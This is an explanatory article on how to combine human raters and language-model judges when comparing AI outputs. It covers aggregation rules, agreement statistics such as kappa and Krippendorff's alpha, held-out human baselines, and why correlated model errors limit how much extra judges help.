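# Designing Mixed Panels of Human and Model Judges for Comparing AI Outputs

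## What is a mixed panel of human and model judges?

A mixed panel is a group of judges that includes at least one person and at least one language model. An evaluator combines their separate judgments into one result. Evaluators use these panels to decide which of two AI outputs is better when there is no answer key, as with two chatbot replies to a request for advice. Most of these evaluations aim to capture human judgment, but people are slow and expensive. Language models are fast and cheap, though they also make mistakes, and several models often make the same ones.

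Suppose a company sends the same 1,000 prompts to two chatbots, A and B. Three model judges, which are language models instructed to pick the better output, compare all 1,000 pairs of answers. Human raters, who may be laypeople or experts, have time to compare 200. Each judgment of one pair is called a pairwise comparison, and the instructions may allow ties. The company then needs an aggregation rule to combine the judgments into one verdict per pair or one estimate for the whole set.

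A's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, but the figure depends on how the company counts ties. For example, with final verdicts of 540 for A, 380 for B and 80 ties, A's win rate is 54% if a tie counts as no win, 58% if it counts as half a win, and about 59% if ties are dropped. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses.

To score the judges themselves, the company also needs a reference label, which is the verdict it treats as correct. This is often the majority view of several human raters, so it already depends on an aggregation rule. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of news summaries that people had checked for unsupported claims. In one, the label follows the majority of three experts on each sentence. In the other, a summary counts as faithful only if all three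 experts give it the top mark, so a single dissenter can change the label.

### From comparisons to a ranking

With two chatbots a win rate is enough. With a dozen it can mislead, because a system that mostly meets weak opponents collects easy wins. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every system a positive strength s and sets the probability that system i beats system j at

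P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

A fitting procedure then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only the ratios between strengths affect the predictions. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, even if no judge ever compared A with C. This prediction assumes that one scale of quality fits all the votes, which is doubtful when raters want different things. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, chatbot A's 540 wins against 380 give it a lead of about 61 points.

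*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 2,038 votes from 779 users, who compared data analyses by 12 language models. Each user submitted a task, saw two complete analyses in random order and voted before learning which model had written which. Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its 366 comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 78.6% of its 551. After adjustment for opponents, Claude Opus 5 led by 133 points, or odds of about 2.15 to 1 in a direct comparison. The 95% interval was wide, from 73 to 196 points, or odds of roughly 1.5 to 3.1 to 1, because the votes were spread across 12 models.

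### Right verdicts and accurate win rates

An evaluator may want the right verdict on each item or an accurate win rate over all of them. These goals call for different panels, because a judge that makes fewer errors can still give a less accurate win rate. If system A is truly better on 500 of 1,000 comparisons without ties, a judge that errs on 200 items, 100 in each direction, still reports the correct win rate of 50%. A second judge that errs on only 60 items, but always in A's favor, reports 56%. This could happen if A writes longer answers and the judge has a length effect, a preference for length beyond what quality justifies.

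Errors that don't favor either answer can also distort the win rate. If A is truly better on 700 of 1,000 items, and a judge is wrong on a fifth of the items regardless of which answer is better, the judge credits A with 560 of those 700 and 60 of the other 300. A's reported win rate is then 62% instead of 70%.

The data-analysis votes show a hint of this gap between the two goals. Sun and colleagues had three model judges compare 500 of the same pairs, and each matched the human vote 66% to 67% of the time. Yet the rankings built from their votes correlated with the human ranking at 0.64, 0.54 and 0.46, where 1 means an identical order. Some of that difference is surely noise, since the 500 votes were spread over a dozen systems. Still, near-equal agreement on individual pairs did not guarantee equally good rankings.

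If the goal is to correct a benchmark's labels, human judges' time is well spent on the doubtful items. But choosing between two chatbots requires knowing the win rate, and for that it is better to have humans judge a random sample, because doubtful items give a distorted picture of the model judges' bias on the rest.

### Five families of aggregation rule

The simplest rule for combining judgments is the pooled majority, in which every judge, human or model, has one vote and the output with the most votes wins. In a panel of two people and three models, the models decide the result whenever all three agree, however the two people vote.

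A weighted vote counts some judges' votes more than others'. The evaluator estimates how reliable each judge is, usually on items with a reference label, and weights their votes accordingly. A person with a weight of 2 ties with two opposing models that each have a weight of 1.

A tiebreak is an extra judgment that the evaluator requests only when earlier judges disagree. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, two models label every claim and a person settles their disagreements without knowing which model gave which label. In about one in ten disagreements, neither model was right and the person supplied a third label.

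In adjudication, a person reviews a selected comparison, and that person's decision replaces the earlier votes. The selection can also include comparisons that nobody disputed. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed 108 items on which exactly one of two model judges matched the benchmark's label, 55 on which neither did, and 20 controls on which both did. The controls give some indication of mistakes that would otherwise have gone undisputed.

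Statistical correction adjusts the overall result without changing individual verdicts. Suppose a model judge gives chatbot A a win rate of 62% over 1,000 prompts. People also judge a random 200 of those prompts, and on that sample A's win rate is 63% according to the model and 57% according to the people. The evaluator subtracts the six-point gap from 62% and reports 56%, with a margin of error that depends heavily on the size of the human sample.

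### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters judges who would often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the raw agreement and c the agreement to expect if each judge kept the same overall share of A and B verdicts but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here is a small invented case of 100 comparisons:

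| | Model prefers A | Model prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prefers A | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Human prefers B | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 80 of the 100 items, so p = 0.80. By chance, they would both pick A with probability 0.65 × 0.75 and both pick B with probability 0.35 × 0.25, so the chance agreement c is 0.575. Kappa is therefore 0.225 / 0.425, or 0.53. If both judges had split their verdicts evenly, c would have been 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

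How an analyst records the verdicts can produce that shift by itself. If the display order is random and the analyst records "first answer" and "second answer" instead of A and B, the verdicts split almost evenly, and the same judgments give the higher kappa. This assumes that neither judge has a strong position effect, which is a change of verdict caused by the order of the answers. In published work, raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), in which people and a model label rule violations instead of comparing outputs, reports 86.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.71 for the same judgments.

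Cohen's kappa handles two judges who have both rated every item. Mixed panels seldom meet that condition, so Krippendorff's alpha is often more convenient for them. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It accepts any number of judges and allows missing ratings as long as each item has at least two. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half the ratings at random in three simulated settings. Alpha stayed within 1% of its true value, while Fleiss' K, a relative of kappa for several raters, came out about a quarter too low. But ratings in a mixed panel are rarely missing at random, and the simulations did not test cases such as a tiebreaker rating only the items on which other judges disagreed.

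A single alpha for the whole panel can also hide which judges disagree with each other. *Tiny Moves* (2026), in which two experts and a model flag errors, avoids this by reporting alpha for the two experts, for each expert with the model, and for all three together. Separate figures matter because human agreement is the natural standard for a model judge. One common form of this standard is the held-out human baseline, which measures how well one human rater agrees with the combined judgment of the others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that without a matched baseline of some kind, a pooled human label can make model judges look as good as people. High agreement also does not establish accuracy, since two judges can make the same mistake.

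### Model judges and model panels

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 compare chatbot answers to 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the same material from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, counting only comparisons where both judges gave a clear verdict. The paper's headline finding of "over 80%" agreement is based on these comparisons. When ties and changed verdicts were included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

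A year later, in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the single large judge with a panel of smaller ones. They worried that a model favors outputs from its own family, so they chose judges from three families: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. The panel voted on right-or-wrong judgments, but its scores were averaged for chatbot comparisons because three judges often produced no clear majority. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4.

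On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel's best single member reached 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87, so voting added almost nothing on these questions. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions, since asking it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. Pooling appears more useful for chatbot comparisons, where the panel's ranking of systems had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 with the public leaderboard, compared with 0.73 for the best member's ranking. All of these panels consisted entirely of models, and human verdicts were used only as the standard for evaluating them.

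### People and models together in 2026

Atasoy and colleagues show one way to involve people, although their task was spotting unsupported claims in summaries, not choosing between two outputs. They began with three labels per summary: the existing human label and one each from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the label if all three matched. Otherwise, two adjudicators reviewed the case separately, with access to the earlier labels and the models' reasons, and then discussed any remaining difference. If they still could not agree, the final label was the majority of all five.

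Oddly, that last step can let the models decide the hardest cases. When two adjudicators disagree on a yes-or-no question, their votes cancel out. The original three labels then decide the result, so the models' answer wins if the two models agree.

When both models contradicted the human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. Some of this may reflect real errors in the old labels, and some may reflect persuasion, since the adjudicators read the models' arguments. Zheng and colleagues found that people who saw GPT-4's reasons for a contrary verdict were willing to change their own choice in 34% of cases. The adjudicators did not review summaries on which all three labels matched, so any errors shared by all three remained.

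Other evaluations keep the two kinds of judge apart. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) reports win rates from three model judges and ratings from five experts and 50 users, but doesn't combine them. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used people to check a model judge, which then worked alone. Fifty participants with relevant expertise each compared one pair of AI-written research reports, with five participants per pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, and it matched the expert majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. It then made 224 choices between reports, which determined the final ranking. Ten pairs are weak evidence for relying on the judge this heavily, since the 95% interval for its 68% agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%. Such a check can reveal that a judge's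 choices differ widely from those of experts, but it doesn't correct the ranking if the judge favors one system's style.

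## How closely do model judges agree with human raters?

On many tasks, a current model judge agrees with a person about as often as a second person would, though on some tasks it still does clearly worse. Claims that models do better than a second person often come from an uneven comparison.

The best-known figures are still from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in win rate between the two chatbots being compared widened. Any judge will therefore show high agreement with people on a benchmark that pairs strong chatbots with weak ones.

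*Rating Roulette* (2025) repeated the test with later models. Qwen 3 agreed with people 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each did so 67% of the time, compared with 83% between people. Ties may have been counted differently across these figures, because GPT-4's 67% is close to its 2023 result with ties and the human 83% is close to the 2023 result without them. The gap is smaller when measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.43 for Qwen 3 and 0.48 between people.

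Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 model judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. A judge's rank changed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a good result on one kind of comparison is weak evidence that the judge will do well on another.

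### Agreement by type of task

People often disagree when they compare AI outputs directly, as the experts did over the AI-written research reports in the study by Artiles and colleagues. *ReFigBench* (2026) covers attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its model judge scores each attempt, and the human rater preferred the higher-scoring attempt 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 59% of the time. But the 72% excludes comparisons that the human rater called a tie. When ties count as a third possible verdict, the judge's agreement with people drops to between 51% and 53%, so it is higher than people's agreement with each other only if the 59% also excludes ties.

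Model judges can agree with experts about which system is best but disagree about most other things. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), frontier models judged medical answers that specialists had already compared. The models generally picked the same best system as the specialists, but they ranked the other systems differently and reported larger gaps between systems. Pooling the models did not help, as the ensemble's average correlation was −0.067.

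In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) tested 25 judges on 1,000 pairs of transcripts from AI customer-service agents. They built each pair by giving an agent better or worse instructions on a criterion such as friendliness, then discarded pairs in which two small models did not detect the intended difference. Each judge scored the transcripts separately, and ties counted as errors. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, at 85%, with 96% on friendliness but only 73% on clarity. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, reached 37%, largely because it gave both transcripts the same score 57% of the time.

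These figures measure agreement with the intended ranking rather than with human raters. The intended ranking matched the majority of three human raters on 85% of the pairs that people checked and the filters kept. If Claude Opus 5's 85% agreement with the intended ranking held on these same pairs, it could agree with the human majority on anywhere from 70% to nearly 100% of them.

Agreement is often higher when judges assess one output against a narrow rule. For the rule violations in *EUDAIMONIA*, two people agreed 89% of the time, and the model judge and a person agreed 87% of the time. Even then, agreement varies by criterion. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), which checks individual facts in meeting summaries, the judge matched the human standard on completeness but fell short on conciseness and faithfulness.

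Agreement also depends on the answer format. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labeled each conversation turn, and the model judge did better on turns where they agreed more. When all five agreed, the judge matched their verdict 93% of the time on a two-way label, but only 63% of the time on a scale with more steps.

### Why the usual comparison favors the model

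Many studies measure how often a model judge matches a pooled human label, such as a majority vote, and then compare that rate with how often two individual raters agree. Pooling cancels out some individual mistakes, so the model is scored against a more reliable label than the individual raters are.

Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, and each person picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A majority of three people is right more often, 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. A model judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with that majority

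0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74%

of the time. The model appears to beat people by six points, although it is no more accurate than they are. Even a model that is right only 73% of the time would equal the 68% between people.

The remedy is to compare individual people with the same majority that the model is compared with. A fourth person with 80% accuracy would also agree with that majority 74% of the time. To calculate this held-out human baseline, the evaluator sets aside each rater in turn and compares their ratings with the majority of the others.

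This correction can erase a model's apparent lead over human raters. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four people and a model graded answers to math and medical questions. The model matched the human majority 82.9% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 77.6% of the time. Under the assumptions of the example above, people who agree with each other that often would match a majority of three about 84% of the time. The model was therefore probably about as good as one more person. This is uncertain because the comparison covers only 35 answers and leaves out three on which the people split evenly.

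The distortion grows with the size of the human panel. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a model judge with the average rating of 16 experts. The judge's correlation with that average was much higher than the mean correlation between pairs of experts, which was just 0.158. But given that pairwise correlation, the standard formula for averages implies that a single expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15, so averaging alone more than doubles the human figure.

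A judge can also pass the held-out baseline but fall well short of the best possible score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes a typical rater's score from that of an ideal model that always predicts the population's average rating. For the 16 experts, the ideal model would reach a correlation of about 0.87.

### A matched baseline on software tasks

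In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, Junda He and colleagues applied the held-out baseline to three software benchmarks. People had rated outputs one at a time on five-point scales, so the study does not test pairwise comparison. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries for content, conciseness and fluency. Six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes that accompany code changes, on how well they described the change and explained the reason for it. Nine students rated 124 pieces of code for readability.

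The table gives Krippendorff's alpha over all items. The held-out human column compares each rater with the median of the others, and each other column compares a model judge with the median of all raters. The "original judge" is the best one from the study that created each benchmark: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

| Criterion | Held-out human | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
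|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content (Java) | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Content (Python) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Conciseness (Java) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Conciseness (Python) | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Fluency (Java) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Fluency (Python) | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
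| Commit: change | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit: reason | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The original judges scored below the held-out human on every row, though the gap was tiny for commit reasons and not statistically significant for readability. Newer judges were not consistently better, and none beat the original judge on more than four of the nine rows.

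CodeVisionary has several agents negotiate a score, and SE-Jury combines several judging strategies. Both ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to limit costs. CodeVisionary did as well as the held-out human on readability and conciseness, but worse on the other criteria. SE-Jury did as well as the human only on readability.

He and colleagues also grouped items by how closely the human raters agreed. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha for content was 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the held-out human's was about zero. The grouping can produce this gap even if the model is no better than the human rater. A summary counts as contested when its three human ratings all differ, so selecting these summaries forces down agreement among the three raters, while the model's rating played no part in the selection.

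To check, the researchers used two human raters to select the contested summaries and put the third in the model's place as judge. This rater beat the baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the baseline by only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python.

On commit messages whose explanations the raters disputed, GPT-4's alpha was 0.63, against 0.40 among the human raters. Against the held-out baseline of 0.57, its lead was only 0.06. Because the commit messages had six raters, the researchers could add another control, using three raters to select the disputed messages and the other three to score them. This reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03.

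Selecting items by rater agreement can also overstate human agreement. On items with unanimous ratings, the held-out rater agrees perfectly with the others by definition. When only the other five raters determined which commit messages counted as unanimous, the held-out rater's alpha fell to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining the reason. GPT-4's alpha was still significantly lower on both.

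For a single summary score, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. On each item, let H be the average distance between two people's ratings, J the average distance between the judge and a person, and R the same distance for a scorer who guesses at random from the overall mix of human ratings. Then

HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H), with w = max(0, R − H).

A judge no better than the random scorer gets 0, and a judge that agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other gets 1. Items have no weight if people disagree on them at least as much as random guessing would predict. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on commit reasons and 0.75 on descriptions of the change, while GPT-4-turbo ranged from 0.29 to 0.66 on code summaries. Several judges scored around 1 on readability, but human agreement there was so weak that the score means little.

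These results may understate how well the same models would choose between two outputs. A judge that is always one point stricter than people will agree with them less on a rating scale, but it can still put two outputs in the right order. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge with this kind of consistent bias. It differed from the human majority by at most one point, and was consistently too strict on completeness and too generous on structure.

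### Where models match one more rater

Other studies find that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, even without the advantage of a pooled label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) replicated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study, 13 models and the three authors, all doctoral students, each classified 100 texts. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 among the students and 0.47 to 0.64 between the students and each model except the oldest. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 among the students and 0.29 to 0.44 between the students and those same models.

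*Auto-Features* (2026), in which judges link features mentioned in car advertisements, reports a similar result. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and a person and 0.64 between two people.

The measure of comparison alone cannot explain why models look worse in the software results. He and colleagues also compared each original judge with individual raters, and people still did better on all nine rows, though the readability gap alone could be due to chance. The tasks probably matter more. Nakamura and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions with written rules, while the software raters used five-point scales for qualities such as fluency. The conversation labels described earlier support this explanation, since the judge did much better with two options than with a longer scale.

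The human standard was also lower in the political science study because the students had no training or practice round. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer rules for one study, alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models then reached 0.54 to 0.64, but two weaker models got worse with the longer instructions.

A model judge's ability to match one person doesn't justify replacing a panel of people with a model. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests judges on pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. Single human judges were noisy, but a panel of three people outscored every model on both datasets.

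### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out comparison into a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items. For categorical verdicts, such as a choice between A and B, it works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model and the share who agree with the absent rater.
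2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the absent rater's, and how often the absent rater's is at least as high as the model's. Equal shares count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's figure, because human judgments cost more. Then test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

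Suppose the model does at least as well as the absent rater on 82% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 86%. A margin of 10 points lowers the threshold the model has to beat from 86% to 76%. With enough items, the model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it would replace.

Contested items can also be useless for comparing the model with the rater left out. When three raters choose between A and B and one is left out, the other two sometimes disagree. Either verdict then matches exactly one of them, so the model and the left-out rater score the same on that item.

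Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. This standard is generous because only one of as many as 24 combinations had to pass on each dataset.

### Raters who share no items

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens when many people contribute a few votes each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Every item still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from different people for different items.

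The evaluator draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. The evaluator then replaces one label per item with the model's verdict, which makes a mixed panel of two people and one model, and calculates alpha again. By default, disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, may rise by up to a tenth. For example, if alpha among people is 0.30, disagreement may rise from 0.70 to 0.77, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.23. The evaluator repeats the draw hundreds of times, and the model passes if the rise stays within this limit in at least 95% of draws.

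In simulations with known answers and 200 items, the test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better models. These rates hardly changed when each rater labeled only a few items.

On real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each pair. Results varied greatly by task, with every model tested passing on one dataset and none passing on four others.

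A pass means little when people barely agree with one another, which is common when they compare AI outputs. On most of the datasets of preferences between AI outputs, alpha among people was below 0.2. In simulations, even random verdicts began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. People agreed more on MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, where alpha was 0.28. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict raised alpha to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's verdict lowered it to 0.24.

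### When few items have more than one human label

Many evaluations do not have three human labels per item, or even two. In *Auto-Features*, the model labeled all 1,301 tasks, but only 108 had labels from two people. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that with so few shared items, the human baseline can be the larger source of uncertainty. In *ReFigBench*, for example, the 95% interval around the judge's 72% extends less than two points either way, while the human figure of 59% comes from 154 pairs and has a margin of about eight points.

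When few items have two human labels, a model judge can appear to agree with people as well as they agree with each other, even when it doesn't. Suppose two people truly agree on 75% of items, and the judge agrees with a person on 70%. If 50 items have two human labels, the measured human agreement will be 70% or lower in about a quarter of studies, so the judge will look at least as good as a person even if its own agreement rate is measured exactly. With 200 such items, this happens in about 6% of studies.

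This assumes that the shared items are a random sample. If evaluators request a second label mainly for difficult items, human agreement will tend to look too low, however many of these labels they collect. The simulations by Omar and colleagues do not settle this problem, because every item in them had at least three human labels.

### What agreement cannot show

An agreement rate does not show which items a judge gets wrong. Three judges that each match the reference label 80% of the time may all be wrong on the same 20% of items, in which case a majority vote among them is no more accurate than any one of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

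Agreement also doesn't show that the reference label is right. A model scores well when it shares the raters' mistakes and loses points when it is right and they are wrong, as probably happened with some of the news summaries that Atasoy and colleagues reviewed. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that the rating criteria for some items allow several valid interpretations, so a judge can give a defensible verdict that differs from the reference label.

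## Why do extra model judges add so little information?

Model judges tend to be wrong on the same items, so an extra judge often repeats a mistake instead of correcting it. Combining nine judges with unrelated errors would be much more accurate than using any one of them, but the nine models mentioned earlier provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

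The case for large panels goes back to the jury theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every judge has the same probability of picking the correct option, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the votes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one judge's vote gives no information about another's. Under these conditions, a majority of three or more judges (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

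If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three judges, 90.1% with nine, and 97.4% with 21. Even very weak judges can form a reliable majority if there are many of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give the example of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, whose majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

They find that conclusion implausible and blame the independence assumption, which can fail even if voters never talk to each other. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists don't confer, but they read the same statistics and rely on the same theories, so if the statistics are misleading, most of them will be wrong together. Model judges similarly vote separately but have learned from overlapping text by similar methods.

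### What shared errors do to a majority

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyzes a simple model of this problem. On each item, a judge copies a shared source with some probability and otherwise decides alone. If the source and the judges are all equally accurate, the correlation between two judges' errors is the square of the copying probability. An error correlation of 0.391, which is the figure for a real panel described below, therefore corresponds to copying on 62.5% of items. For judges who are each right 70% of the time, the model gives these majority accuracies:

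| Number of judges | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 71.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 70.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 70.0% |

With correlated errors, the panel gets worse after the third judge. When the source is right, each judge is right about 89% of the time, and the majority is almost always right. When the source is wrong, each judge is right only 26% of the time, and adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely. A very large panel is therefore as accurate as the source. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) describes a similar conclusion that Dietrich and List reached in 2004, that voters who all draw on a few unreliable sources can't become more reliable than those sources, however many voters there are.

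Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's jury theorem still holds for correlated votes if their average correlation stays below a limit, which gets stricter as the jury grows (explained in Kaniovski 2008, *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*). Pivato extends the large-jury part of this result to many other voting rules, again provided that the average dependence between voters becomes small as their number rises. A panel that grows by adding models with the same habits doesn't meet that condition.

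Kaniovski later found that positive correlation lowers a competent jury's accuracy, and that adding jurors to such a jury can reduce its accuracy before improving it. This holds when pairwise correlations describe all the dependence between jurors. But he also found a family of juries in which correlation doesn't affect accuracy. For three judges who are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.391, his formula for the first case gives a majority accuracy of 68.5%, and his formula for the second gives 78.4%.

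Three-judge panels with the same average error correlation can differ in accuracy, depending on how their errors cluster. An item that all three judges get wrong adds three pairs of matching errors, while an item that exactly two get wrong adds only one, but either item gives the panel one wrong majority verdict. For a given correlation, a panel is therefore more accurate if its errors are concentrated on a few items that all three judges get wrong. An evaluator has to measure a panel's accuracy against reference labels because average correlation alone doesn't determine it.

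### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. To derive it, score each judge 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. Let v be the variance of one judge's scores, assumed equal for all judges, and r the average correlation between two judges' scores. The sum of k judges' scores has variance

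kv + k(k − 1)rv,

where the first term comes from the judges separately and the second from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average, v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k. The average of n independent judges would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 items and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about nine. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, they will both be wrong on about 17. For nine judges with that average correlation, the effective number of votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

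As k grows, n approaches 1 / r, which is about 2.6 here. A hundred such judges would be worth 2.52 votes. Lowering the correlation to 0.20 would help much more, since nine judges would then be worth about 3.5 votes. The 1 / r limit assumes that each new judge is as closely correlated with the panel as the existing judges are with each other.

The effective number of votes measures how independent the judges' errors are, not how accurate the judges are. If the tenth judge flipped a coin, its errors would be uncorrelated with everyone else's, and the effective number of votes would rise from 2.18 to 2.62 even though the panel would have gained no information about any item.

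### A test of nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured these quantities for nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main tests used 1,000 items from each of three text-inference datasets, with the majority verdict of 100 people as the reference label. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of AI outputs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better output in each pair is predetermined.

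| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

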